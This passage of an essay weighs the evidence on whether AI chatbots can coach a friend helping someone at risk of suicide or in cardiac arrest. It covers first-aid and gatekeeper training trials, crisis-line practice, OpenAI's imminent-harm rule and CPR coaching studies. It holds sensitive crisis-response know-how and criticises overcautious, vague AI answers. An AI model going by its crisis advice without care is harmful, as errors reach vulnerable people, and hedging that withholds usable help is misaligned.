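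The researchers also asked parents what they had done for a teenager who was struggling, and scored the answers from 0 to 12 against the ALGEE action plan. Both groups averaged below 3 at every interview. Parents may have done more than they thought to mention on the phone, but the trained parents don't seem to have been working through ALGEE at home.

The teenagers' own ratings came from a small sample. After one year, 8 of 22 struggling teenagers in the mental health group said their mother had supported them very well, compared with 6 of 10 in the Red Cross group. After two years, it was 8 of 20 compared with 2 of 11. The team had wanted 990 families and at least 128 teenagers with a problem at follow-up, but had only 32 such teenagers at each interview, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Kitchener and Jorm were both on the team, so hostility among the researchers is unlikely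 to explain the disappointing result.

In one unfavorable finding, 36% of teenagers in the mental health group reported high distress after a year, compared with 17% in the Red Cross group. By the second year the two groups were level. With so many outcomes measured, this difference may well be due to chance, though a chance difference in the training's favor would probably have been publicized.

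Cochrane's 2023 review, *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health*, covers 21 randomised trials with 22,604 participants. Only three of the trials, with 3,939 participants, compared training with no training and had usable figures on people's mental health six to twelve months later. The odds ratio was 0.88, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 1.28, which includes a sizeable effect in one direction and a smaller one in the other. All three results were at high risk of bias, and the reviewers declined to draw a conclusion.

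*Mental health first aid training works* (Morgan, Reavley and Ross, 2023), written by the team that did the 2018 meta-analysis, objects to the way people read this and argues that a lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none. Several of the studies measured everyone's mental health, including people whom nobody had helped, which is a serious problem. Suppose trained teachers help two students in a school of 200, and each improves by half a standard deviation. The school's average would rise by 0.005 standard deviations, which no trial could detect.

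They also argue that nobody wants to scrap general first aid courses, even though no good trial has shown that these improve the health of the people who get first aid. This comparison is less convincing. A first aid course teaches people to press on a bleeding wound, and doctors know how that affects the bleeding. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of how "give support and information" affects a suicidal man. Rachel Richardson, who led the Cochrane review, regards the effect on people's mental health as the key test, and it isn't yet known whether the course passes.

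Richardson also names two ways the training could do harm. A first aider might direct someone to a service that isn't available, or might feel too responsible for a situation that is beyond them. An AI could make the first mistake with thousands of users. Before it tells Maya to call a mobile crisis team, it should check that one serves Dan's area and goes out at midnight.

Researchers have hardly looked for such harms. The Cochrane reviewers found no published data on them, and none of the 26 studies in the review by Yeoh and colleagues examined them. In an early trial, *Mental health first aid training in a workplace setting*, the researchers saw no justification for a systematic search because they were only evaluating a course. Morgan and colleagues say that evaluations of the course usually do investigate harms, but in types of studies that Cochrane's rules exclude. The limited evidence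 is mixed. Jorm and colleagues saw no evidence in their trainees' stories that overconfidence had led anyone to take on too much. But *Comparison of Online Resilience and Psychological Safety Courses* describes a study in which 57 relatives of military veterans were more distressed after the course than before, though the difference was no longer significant six months later.

The 2025 survey by Morgan and colleagues was about the help people received rather than the training course. The researchers asked 1,116 adults who had recently had a mental health problem, and had got support from someone close, what that person had done. They counted how many of the actions matched the guidelines. People who had received more of the recommended actions were more likely to think that the support had improved their mental health (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one).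 Among those who had seen a mental health professional, the correlation between the number of recommended actions and feeling that the helper had got them to go was 0.49.

This is the best evidence so far that the recommended kind of help is good for people, but it all comes from one questionnaire. Someone who is grateful to a friend may remember that friend as a better listener, and someone who would have recovered anyway may credit the friend. One of the survey's results also fits poorly with the guidelines, which advise helpers not to say that suicide is wrong or how much it would hurt family and friends. People whose helpers had said these things reported slightly more benefit. The researchers suggest that any conversation about suicidal thoughts may be better than none. This is a reason not to give Maya a list of forbidden phrases that leaves her afraid to speak, though it hardly justifies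 making Dan feel guilty.

### Gatekeeper training

Research on gatekeeper courses has a similar gap. The largest recent trial, *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 84 schools in Yunfu, a relatively poor city in southern China, to an eight-session course or a waiting list. Of the 4,140 class teachers, those in the course schools scored 1.05 standard deviations higher on knowledge about suicide and 1.00 higher on how competent they felt. These effects are large, and well above those in the mental health first aid trials.

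There is less evidence on skill. The Yunfu teachers practised in groups of three, taking turns as gatekeeper, student at risk and observer. But the researchers measured results with questionnaires and didn't score anyone's performance in a conversation.

The teachers did report behaving differently. Over the following year, teachers in the course schools identified 2,096 students as being at risk of suicide, compared with 1,335 in the waiting schools. They talked to 37% of these students and referred 20% to professional help, while teachers in the waiting schools talked to 22% and referred 12%. That is roughly 420 referrals compared with 160. The difference is impressive if the teachers' reports are accurate, although some of the additional students may not have been at risk.

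Other trials have had less encouraging results for behaviour. *Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students* describes two. In a 2012 trial, social work students who took QPR gained more knowledge, skills and confidence that they could act as gatekeepers than a waiting group did, but gatekeeping and referrals rose in both groups. In a 2024 trial, students who learned gatekeeper skills felt better prepared than those who took a suicide prevention module without them, but were no more likely to use the skills.

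Some studies have found effects on young people's suicidal thoughts and behaviour and others haven't, according to *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026). The Yunfu researchers didn't collect data on what happened to the students.

The gains also fade, quickly at first. In Yunfu, the teachers' lead in knowledge fell from 1.05 to 0.59 within six months and then to 0.52 by the end of the year. Their sense of competence followed almost the same path. Chen and colleagues recommend a refresher after six months. Some knowledge can last much longer. A study in *Suicide prevention training for allied health professionals within healthcare environments* tested gatekeepers 21 months after their course. They scored slightly lower than at the end of the course but higher than before it.

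Few people in Maya's position take these courses. The Dutch training that von Spreckelsen and colleagues studied follows the QPR method, is free and online, and takes about an hour. Even so, only 1,142 of the 9,182 participants were relatives, friends or others who came for personal reasons. About 40% of this group had dropped out by the final questionnaire, compared with 15% of those who took the course for work or study.

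### From a course to an AI's advice

It's tempting to reason that training helps helpers, so AI coaching built on the training will help people at risk. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

1. *Training makes helpers more knowledgeable and confident.* Trials support this well, at least for the first six months.
2. *More knowledgeable and confident helpers give better help.* They report giving somewhat more of it. Whether it is better remains open, and the trial with parents found no clear improvement.
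3. *Better help leaves people better off.* Many people who have received help think so, but no trial has shown it.
4. *What works for everyday problems also works in a crisis.* There is very little evidence on this. Only 124 of the 1,116 people in the 2025 survey had been at immediate risk of suicide, and the trials mostly counted help with any mental health problem.
5. *An AI can get across in a few minutes what an instructor teaches in a course.* None of these trials tested an AI.

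A rough calculation shows how much smaller the effect of training can be on the person at risk than on the trainee. In the 2018 meta-analysis, trainees' intentions to help were about 0.55 standard deviations stronger at up to six months, and intentions correlated at 0.27 with the help people later gave. If that link is entirely causal and training works only through intentions, the help improves by 0.55 × 0.27, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The estimates for parental support in the trial with teenagers were similar, at 0.17 and 0.16, though neither was distinguishable from zero. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.37, the survey's correlation between good support and feeling better, gives an improvement of about 0.055 standard deviations for the person at risk.

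A trial would need more than 5,000 helped people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The trial planned in *Mental Health First Aid training for Chile and Argentina* will have 240 participants in total. The true effect could be larger, since training may also work in other ways, or it could be zero, but trials of the usual size are unlikely to show which.

Defenders of AI coaching can reasonably reply that much of this loss needn't happen to Maya. She already intends to help, and she would read the advice minutes before she needs it, so she would have little time to forget it. An AI can also choose what to tell her. The suicide guidelines contain 164 statements, and those in *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* contain 325, far more than anyone will remember from a course. Ross and colleagues admit that the added complexity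 may put off some first aiders. They also cite a study in which people who had downloaded the guidelines used them to help someone, so written advice can reach people outside a classroom.

This reply assumes that forgetting is the main problem, which the trials give some reason to doubt. In the meta-analysis, trainees still clearly knew more than people who hadn't been trained at up to six months, but the two studies that measured the quality of their help found no difference on average. The parents in the Australian trial still knew more after a year, but how they supported their children had not detectably improved. Both results rest on small numbers. But if people remember what to do and still don't do it, a reminder won't be enough. They may have lost their nerve, or the teenager may not have wanted to talk.

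The reply also depends on Maya asking in time, describing Dan well enough to get the right advice, and being able to do in front of him what she has read on a screen. Practice may help, since Yeoh and colleagues report that students gained more when simulations followed the course. An AI could offer very brief practice by asking Maya to type the first thing she plans to say to Dan and suggesting a change if it sounds like an accusation. This should take a minute at most, and she should skip it if it would delay her.

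Helpers would be easier to find for a trial of AI coaching than for a trial of a course. The trial with parents had too little data because most of the parents had no struggling teenager to help, whereas everyone who asks an AI what to do for a friend in trouble already has someone to help. So many people use chatbots that a company could probably find 5,000 such helpers for each group. Finding out how the friends were doing afterwards would be harder, because they would have to agree to be asked.

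## How crisis lines guide callers who are worried about someone else

Crisis line counsellors have coached worried friends and relatives since at least the early 1990s. Their work is the closest human precedent for an AI that advises Maya, because they usually get one conversation, seldom speak to the person at risk, and often don't learn what happened afterwards.

The US 988 Lifeline has a tip sheet for these calls. Gould and colleagues list its five pieces of advice to counsellors:

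1. Find out enough from the caller to gauge how serious the risk is, and consider where the information comes from and whether it is sound.
2. Collect contact details and anything else that identifies the person at risk.
3. Coach the caller on how to talk to the person and connect them to more help. The caller might join a three-way call, remove things the person could use to kill themselves, keep watch, or take the person to emergency care.
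4. Contact the person directly if the caller can't or won't do more.
5. Call 911 if the risk is imminent and nothing else will keep the person safe.

A counsellor would therefore ask Maya what exactly Dan wrote, whether she read it herself and where he lives, and then help her work out what to say at his door. Maya would do most of the work herself. 988 Lifeline's current policy, *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* (2024), requires counsellors to use the "least invasive and most collaborative actions" with callers who are worried about someone else, and to send emergency services against someone's will only as a last resort.

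A companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, tells counsellors to confirm that the caller is "willing and able" to take steps such as removing pills or keeping watch. An AI can easily skip this question before giving Maya a list of tasks. The guide also limits her watch to a manageable period before a professional sees Dan. It says she can take away his pills if she is willing and able, a question on which the expert panels behind the mental health first aid guidelines couldn't agree.

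Counsellors also ask for the caller's own contact details and relationship to the person at risk. The guide recommends letting callers stay anonymous in only two situations. One is when naming them could put somebody in danger, for instance if the caller is a victim of that person's violence. The other is when the report matters more than who makes it, as when a stranger sees someone climbing over the rail of a bridge.

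Counsellors in Quebec begin with how the caller is feeling. *L'intervention auprès des proches aidants d'individus suicidaires* (Leclerc, 2016), a doctoral essay on these calls, explains that counsellors let callers talk about their fear and calm them if they are panicking. If the caller is also suicidal, the counsellor treats them as a person at risk. To avoid overloading first-time callers, counsellors at the Drummondville centre where Leclerc worked give them the essential information and one concrete task that will help establish how urgent the danger is, then ask them to call back.

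### What happened on 172 calls

The study by Gould and colleagues is the most detailed account of what counsellors do with these calls. Between December 2016 and October 2018, 30 counsellors at six US crisis centres filled in a form after each call about someone they judged to be at imminent risk of suicide. The forms covered 172 calls, 39 of them handled by one counsellor. The counsellors averaged more than six years on the phones. The researchers had recruited eight centres, but two had protocols that didn't include assessing the risk of a person who wasn't on the line.

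Two thirds of the callers were women, and nearly two thirds of the people they were worried about were men. Callers tended to be older than the person at risk. Family members made 47% of the calls, friends made 41%, and the rest came from people such as teachers, co-workers and the parents of a child's friend. Just over a third of callers got their information by seeing the person face to face. Others relied on texts (22%), phone calls (19%) or social media (15%), and 9% had heard it second-hand.

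Callers could usually report what the person had said or planned. In 85% of cases the person had expressed an intent to die, in 63% they had a plan, and in 52% they had chosen a method. Callers knew much less about the person's inner state and history. Apart from suicidal thoughts, counsellors had no information about each sign of suicidal desire, such as hopelessness or feeling like a burden, on roughly half to three quarters of calls. On 78 of the 172 calls, they couldn't establish whether a suicide attempt was already under way.

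Even so, the counsellor or the caller took or agreed to at least one step on every call but one. They contacted emergency services on 100 calls (58.1%) and relied entirely on other measures on 71 (41.3%). The rate of contacting emergency services is somewhat higher than the roughly 46% among people at imminent risk who call for themselves. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 calls from that group.

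Counsellors most often contacted a mobile crisis team (48 calls) or emergency services (45). Callers most often agreed to contact emergency services themselves (57). Far fewer agreed to keep watch on the person (18), speak with them (13), take them to a hospital (12), involve somebody else (12) or remove the means of suicide (8). The form had no option for speaking with the person, so counsellors had to write it in, and the real number may well be higher. The study therefore contains little about coaching a caller on what to say, which is what Maya wants from the AI.

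When counsellors contacted emergency services, they or the caller also arranged some other kind of help on 78% of calls. When callers contacted emergency services themselves, other help was arranged on only 25%. Gould and colleagues take this to mean that counsellors had callers dial 911 only when nothing else seemed feasible. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, that callers hang up to dial 911. Maya can leave a chat open while she phones, so an AI that tells her to call an ambulance should also tell her what to do until it comes.

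The next table shows which calls tended to involve emergency services.

| | Calls | Emergency services contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Caller was a friend | 70 | 71% |
| Caller was a family member | 80 | 43% |
| Caller's information didn't come from seeing the person | 87 | 68% |
| Caller's information came from seeing the person | 63 | 44% |
| Caller was of high-school age or younger | 19 | 79% |
| Caller was a young adult | 72 | 67% |
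| Caller was middle-aged | 62 | 45% |
| Suicide attempt in progress | 31 | 81% |
| Counsellor couldn't tell whether there was an attempt | 78 | 67% |
| No attempt in progress | 63 | 37% |
| Person planned to act within a few hours | 53 | 75% |
| Person planned to act later | 22 | 23% |

None of the counsellor characteristics the researchers tested, including training and experience, detectably affected whether a call led to emergency contact. The severity of the danger clearly did, which is reassuring. But emergency contact was almost as common when it was not known whether there was an attempt as when one was known to be under way.

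It is less clear why friends' calls ended this way so much more often than relatives' calls. Relatives were more likely to have seen the person (58% against 16% of friends), and someone in the same house can stay with them or drive them to hospital. Relatives may also be more reluctant to have police come to the home. The researchers tested each characteristic separately, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

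Maya is Dan's friend, hasn't seen him tonight, and doesn't know whether he has taken anything. About seven in ten calls with each of these features involved emergency contact. But the study only included calls where the counsellor had already judged the risk to be imminent, usually because the person at risk had said they meant to die. "Done" is vaguer than that, so a counsellor might not have judged Dan to be at imminent risk. Getting someone to his door would resolve more of the uncertainty than asking Maya more questions.

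Gould and colleagues conclude that counsellors seem to be following the Lifeline's policy of choosing the least invasive option. That may be right, but the evidence comes from the counsellors' own accounts of their calls. Nobody listened in or checked whether the people at risk were in as much danger as the counsellors reported, or whether another response would have worked better. The researchers had no ethical or practical way to get callers' consent for a follow-up, so the figures show only what callers agreed to do, and some may have done nothing.

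The centres often had little information about what happened after someone contacted emergency services. Counsellors contacted them 45 times, and the centre knew that they had found the person in 20 of those cases and that a hospital had admitted the person in one. When the caller contacted emergency services instead, the centre usually didn't know whether they had sent anybody.

### Whether coaching relatives helps the person at risk

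*Comparison of the Effects of Four Suicide Prevention Programs* (Mishara, Houle and Lavoie, 2005) is one of the few studies with outcomes for the person at risk. More than a third of the friends and relatives who called Suicide Action Montréal, a crisis line, were worried about a man aged 20 to 55. Men of that age had the highest risk of suicide and were less likely than women to call for themselves, so the centre tried to reach them through these callers.

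Leclerc describes the four programmes. The first was an information meeting, and the second added a phone call a week later. The third aimed to get the man quickly into specialised mental health services. In the fourth, a counsellor supported the friend or relative by phone for up to eight weeks. The centre had also planned family meetings, but too few people wanted to involve another family member.

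The results look impressive. According to the friends and relatives, 25 men had attempted suicide in the two months before the study and 9 in the two months after it. The number with serious suicidal thoughts fell from 97 to 45. The friends and relatives also felt less distressed and found it much easier to communicate with the man.

But everybody in the trial got one of the programmes, so there was no untreated control group. People tend to ring a crisis line when things are at their worst, and many crises ease within two months whether or not anyone gets coaching. The timing of calls also distorts the count of attempts. If a woman rings because her brother has just tried to kill himself, his attempt falls in the "before" period, and the "after" figure will probably be lower whatever the programme does. Leclerc raises a similar concern about relatives' reports, because relatives are especially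 likely to report suicidal thoughts when they first ask for help.

Random assignment could still show which programme worked best. Phone support seemed to do better than the others, particularly on communication and on how well relatives coped, while the rapid-referral programme didn't increase the use of services, which was its purpose. But even these comparisons are weak evidence. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies and found only two randomised trials, including this one. They rated it at high risk of bias because of inconsistent participant numbers, errors in the table of results, and many unexplained dropouts. *Le rôle des proches dans la prévention du suicide* (2008), which Mishara co-wrote, presents Quebec's interventions with friends and family as proven effective, but this trial can't support that claim.

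An older study from Quebec City, Veilleux (1991), did have a comparison group. Leclerc reports that it followed fifty friends and relatives who had contacted the city's suicide prevention centre. Some had a three-hour meeting with a counsellor about suicide, the available services, and how to help while respecting their own limits. The others only answered questionnaires. Two years later, those who had attended the meeting felt worse, with more guilt and a stronger sense that the suicidal person was manipulating them. They were perhaps also more likely to still be in touch with that person, whereas more people in the comparison group had withdrawn.

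Veilleux's explanation is that the meeting drew people further into the helping role, so the suicidal person leaned on them instead of looking for professional help. The study was small and not properly randomised, so this may be wrong, and the suicidal people may have been better off because fewer friends had left them. Still, the study is a reason for an AI to involve other people from the start, so that Dan's safety doesn't depend on Maya alone.

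Better evidence comes from a Michigan programme that trained adults to support suicidal teenagers and encourage them to stick to their treatment. Undark's *A Friends-and-Family Intervention for Preventing Teen Suicide* (2019) reports that teenagers whose chosen adults got the training were nearly seven times less likely to die over the following decade than those who got only standard care. That ratio may rest on a small number of deaths, since deaths are rare even among teenagers at high risk, but no earlier trial with such teenagers had found any change in death rates. The adults were also in a much better position than Maya, who has twenty minutes and wasn't chosen by Dan. The teenagers had named the adults themselves and already had a treatment plan.

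### What a counsellor can do that a chatbot usually can't

The table lists what a counsellor could do for Maya that an AI in an ordinary chat window can't, and how often counsellors did each of these things on the 172 calls. An AI connected to a phone line could do some of them.

| What a counsellor can do | Calls | What an AI can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a mobile crisis team | 48 | Maya rings 988 and asks for one |
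| Contact emergency services | 45 | Maya or somebody with her calls |
| Contact the person at risk | 4 | Maya, his sister or a neighbour keeps trying |
| Join a three-way call with the caller and the person | no separate count | Maya rings 988 on speaker once she is with Dan, if he agrees |
| Follow up later | no count | Maya comes back to the chat |

Counsellors hardly ever contacted the person at risk, even though they had contact details on about a third of calls, so an AI's inability to do this may matter less than it first appears. On 76 calls (44%), the caller agreed to take all the steps and the counsellor recorded none of their own. An AI could in principle have coached those callers. On the other 95 calls with some action, the counsellor did something too, but the study counted giving out information as a step, and an AI can do that.

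The mobile crisis team is a bigger loss. It was the counsellors' main alternative to police and ambulances, and they arranged it themselves. An AI that can't do this may send more people to 911 than a good counsellor would, because everyone knows that number. It should instead refer Maya to people who can arrange a team. People worried about someone else can call, text or chat with 988, according to ACF (2024), a US government agency. But the AI shouldn't promise her a team, because some centres may not assess Dan's risk unless he joins the call.

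Gauging the risk carries over fairly well from crisis lines to AI. Like an AI, a counsellor who has never met Dan depends on what Maya reports, although a voice on the phone conveys information that typed words don't. Human counsellors also don't always follow their guidelines. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened to 1,431 crisis calls. Counsellors failed to ask about suicidal thoughts on half of them, and in four cases told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Developers can at least test whether an AI asks about suicidal thoughts every time.

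The AI can't send anyone to help Dan, so it doesn't need his surname or address, and there are good privacy reasons not to ask for them. But Maya will need his exact address, including the flat number, if she or a friend has to call an ambulance, so the AI should tell her to have it ready.

An AI can coach Maya without a counsellor's special powers, but it can't take over if she feels unable to help Dan. A counsellor who hears "I can't do this" can contact Dan or send someone. When Maya types those words to an AI, nothing will happen unless she or another person acts. The AI then has to help her find someone else, for example by drafting a message to Dan's sister or giving her the 988 number to call at once, and stay with her until she has passed on the problem.

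Follow-up is the hardest part to replace. SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017) describes a study of people who had called crisis lines about their own suicidal thoughts. About 80% of those who got follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, though they had agreed to take part in an evaluation and so may have been more grateful than most. The 988 Lifeline (2025) now requires its centres to offer follow-up to people who report suicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours. Friends and relatives have had less consistent support, though 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* mentions follow-up after third-party calls among the services centres offered in 2015.

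An AI can ask Maya to write again after she has seen Dan, but she may not. Counsellors in Drummondville ask every friend or relative who calls to ring back, but few do. Leclerc suggests that some callers hang up feeling confident, then find the suicidal person won't cooperate, and don't dare to ring again. The four women Leclerc interviewed appreciated it when the centre rang them. Since the AI usually can't do that, it should tell Maya before she leaves what to do if Dan won't open the door or tells her to go away.

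## Exact instructions or general advice

Suppose Dan doesn't open the door. Before Maya left, the AI could have told her to "seek appropriate support" if that happened. Or it could have told her to ring his phone and listen for it inside, ask the neighbour for a spare key, and call an ambulance if she can see him on the floor and he doesn't react to shouting. She can act on the detailed version at once, but more of it can turn out to be wrong.

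Some people think an AI should give only general advice in an emergency and refer the helper to professionals. It can't see the patient, it may have misunderstood the helper, and a wrong instruction can injure someone. A popular chatbot could also repeat the same mistake to everyone who describes the same problem. Others reply that vague advice does harm too, because the helper loses time working out what it means while the patient gets worse. Some of the students in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment didn't know what to do, and advice like "consider getting help" would have told them little.

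### OpenAI's rule on imminent harm

OpenAI (2025) favored general advice in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The section "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" said the assistant should speak up about danger but avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it was wrong. The assistant should admit that it lacks training, suggest safety precautions, and offer generic advice that is common knowledge or general best practice, "without detailing what the advice should be used for". OpenAI gave this rule the highest of its five levels of authority, so neither a user nor a company building an emergency app on the model could switch it off.

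OpenAI's main example is a user who smells gas in the kitchen and asks what to do first. In the approved answer, the assistant says the user "might consider leaving the area immediately", could air the room if that's safe, and might then contact the emergency services or the gas company, because the assistant isn't a trained professional. In the rejected answer, the assistant tells the user to open the windows, unplug the stove and run to a neighbour's, and to try the main valve in the basement if that fails.

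The rejected answer is bad mainly because its advice is wrong. Pulling out a plug can make a spark, and every extra task keeps the person in a house full of gas. A safe answer could also be exact: get everyone out now, don't touch any switches or light anything, and phone the gas emergency line from outside. That is standard safety advice, and it's easier to follow than advice worded as "might consider". OpenAI compared a vague good answer with an exact bad one, so the example doesn't show that vagueness made the good one better.

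Other examples in the document are less cautious. When a stranger is lingering outside the user's home at night, the approved answer is a numbered list of immediate steps, starting with calling the emergency services. When a user mentions suicide, OpenAI rejects a reply that opens with "I am not a therapist" and goes straight to a hotline number. When a user chops vegetables with a loose grip, the assistant should point out the grip, and OpenAI rejects a bare recommendation to consult professional guidance as unhelpful. But the same sentence is part of the approved answer for someone about to use a chainsaw for the first time. The difference makes sense if the right amount of detail depends on how much damage a mistake would do.

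In all the examples under the imminent-harm rule, the user is the one in danger. The wording also covers Dan, since it concerns harm to "an individual", but a hint is much less useful to a helper. Someone who smells gas already half knows to leave, so a hint may be enough, but a woman kneeling beside a man who has stopped breathing can't act on a hint.

OpenAI may also have a commercial reason for caution, since it lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the document's aims. If a helper breaks someone's rib while following an exact instruction, a lawyer can trace the injury to the answer, whereas hardly anyone will blame a disclaimer for a death that happens while the helper is reading it. But in the same document, OpenAI also promises users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which is hard to reconcile with giving only general advice to avoid blame.

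OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least three times since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for teenage users in December 2025 and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits in August 2026. Neither note mentions the imminent-harm rule. A larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and organises the guidance around five values, including care and minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

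Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the new version are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, though its explanation of what the top-level rules are for puts less stress on physical harm. He also complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about hard cases, which is much the same problem as with the gas leak.

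The gas-leak rule is therefore best read as OpenAI's position in October 2025. The new emphasis on foreseeable consequences fits exact instructions a little better, since a helper who gets only a hint may foreseeably do nothing. It is unclear how much any of this changes what ChatGPT tells a frightened user, because OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### How dispatchers coach CPR

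Cardiac arrest is the best case for exact instructions. Brain damage begins within minutes after the heart stops, often before an ambulance arrives. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) keeps some blood moving until it does. More than 350,000 Americans a year have a cardiac arrest outside hospital and roughly 9% survive, according to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*. Only 2% of Americans hold a CPR certificate, so the person nearest the patient usually needs someone to tell them what to do.

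A dispatcher on an emergency line typically goes through these steps with the caller:

1. *Get the address and send an ambulance.* The coaching starts while the crew is on its way.
2. *Ask whether the person is awake and breathing normally.* If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher assumes a cardiac arrest. Many patients gasp for a while after their heart stops, and callers easily mistake this for breathing.
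3. *Get everyone into position.* The caller puts the phone on speaker, lays the person flat on the floor and kneels beside the chest.
4. *Start compressions.* For an adult, the caller puts the heel of one hand on the centre of the chest and the other hand on top, then pushes down at least five centimetres, 100 to 120 times a minute, letting the chest rise fully each time.
5. *Keep going.* The caller counts aloud so that the dispatcher can hear whether the pace is right. If somebody else is there, they look for a defibrillator.

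When an adult collapses suddenly, dispatchers usually leave rescue breaths out of the CPR instructions because they are hard to teach over the phone. Breaths matter more for small children and people who have nearly drowned. The caller doesn't need to understand any of this, because the dispatcher has already made the decisions.

People who get CPR from a layperson outside a hospital are two to four times as likely to survive, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. CPR probably doesn't cause all of that difference, because someone who collapses in front of other people is more likely to get CPR and also gets an ambulance sooner.

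Places that have introduced or improved telephone coaching have generally seen more bystanders start CPR and more patients survive. Much of this evidence compares the same area before and after the change, or calls with and without coaching, so other improvements in emergency care may account for some of the gain. A trial that refused instructions to a control group would be unethical. Still, the physiology is well understood and the results point in the same direction, so the support for telephone coaching is much stronger than for most advice to helpers.

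Dispatchers can be blunt partly because starting compressions unnecessarily is much less harmful than delaying them when they are needed. A minute of compressions on a patient whose heart is beating will hurt and may crack a rib, but it seldom does serious damage. If the heart has stopped and the dispatcher waits to be certain, the patient will probably die. Telling the caller to start pressing can therefore be right even when the diagnosis is uncertain.

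### ChatCPR and 12 real emergency calls

A study described by Mass General Brigham tested the CPR directions given by AI voice assistants, found them lacking, and recommended that people use the emergency services instead. That advice was sensible for those products, but it's a poor guide to current chatbots.

*An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Instructor* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2026) is a much better guide. The researchers first gave six general-purpose models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral) simulated emergencies, such as a drowning or a collapse while jogging, with patients from toddlers to pensioners. They scored the answers against two checklists drawn from CPR guidelines. The first covers basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, and the second covers more advanced steps that give the patient the best chance, such as letting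 the chest rise fully between compressions.

Horvat reports in *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* that the general models did well on the basics but missed important parts of high-quality resuscitation. The team then built an agent, ChatCPR, from dispatcher training materials and CPR best practice, and revised it repeatedly to remove specific errors. For the final test, they compared ChatCPR's instructions with those given by dispatchers in 12 publicly available recordings of real 911 calls.

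| | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| Six general models, simulated emergencies, average | 90% | 70% |
| Lowest general model | 79% (Gemini) | 61% (Llama) |
| Highest general model | 97% (Grok and Claude) | 75% (ChatGPT) |
| ChatCPR, simulated emergencies | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers, 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where ChatCPR did better than the dispatchers on every call. The general chatbots' 90% can't be fairly compared with the dispatchers' 85%, because the chatbots weren't tested on the 12 real calls, and a simulated caller doesn't scream, drop the phone or fail to get a heavy man off a sofa. According to UC San Diego, dispatchers most often fell short in assessing the patient, saying how deep and fast to press, and telling the caller to let the chest rise.

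Even that comparison somewhat favors ChatCPR. The calls had already ended when it generated its instructions, so nobody gave chest compressions based on them, and the scores measure how complete the instructions were. A dispatcher who skips the point about letting the chest rise and instead counts loudly for a terrified caller loses marks but may save the patient. The team also built ChatCPR to follow guidelines, then scored it on how well it followed them. The dispatchers were doing several things at once, under stress, and presumably didn't know that anyone would later score them on a checklist.

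Twelve calls are also very few for a system that might advise thousands of people. If ChatCPR missed a basic step on one call in five, it would still complete 12 calls without a miss about 7% of the time (0.8¹² = 0.069). The results rule out a very unreliable agent, but they are quite compatible with a failure rate of one in ten.

The researchers want real-world trials before anyone relies on it. *ChatCPR*, the team's essay in Sensible Medicine, calls for links to existing 911 systems and human oversight as a first step. Bystanders who attempt CPR in good faith have strong legal protection, but the essay raises the unsettled question of how far that protection extends to the company whose software coached them. Until courts or legislatures answer it, companies will have a motive to keep their chatbots vague.

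For someone who finds a friend on the floor, the general models matter more than ChatCPR, because most people have a general chatbot on their phones. Most of these models now have newer versions, so the scores in the table probably understate what they can do. Even a list of compression steps that scores 90% is much more useful than advice to consider contacting a professional. But the first step in that list has to be a call to the emergency number on speaker. The call brings an ambulance, and the dispatcher can hear the room and will usually coach the helper. If the dispatcher starts giving instructions, the helper should follow them and put the chat aside, since following two coaches with slightly different counts is worse than following either alone.

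Developers could also have a chatbot switch to a script that experts have checked as soon as a user describes a collapse, instead of relying on what a general model writes. ChatCPR is free for anyone to adapt for this. It's unclear whether the October 2025 Model Spec would have allowed it. The spec forbade advice that could injure someone if it was wrong, and a strict reading would rule out CPR instructions because badly placed compressions can injure. But the spec also allowed general best practice, and a looser reading would include CPR, which is a clear example. The rule should be rewritten so that developers know whether a chatbot may explain chest compressions.

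### Whether the lesson carries over to Dan

If Maya finds Dan unconscious and not breathing, everything about CPR applies to him directly. If he instead opens the door, drunk and tearful, and asks what she's doing there, his life may still be at risk. But there are three reasons to doubt that line-by-line coaching would work as well then.

CPR has a fixed procedure, but what Maya should say depends on how Dan replies. A script for even four exchanges would have to branch so often that Maya couldn't learn it in twenty minutes, let alone while driving.

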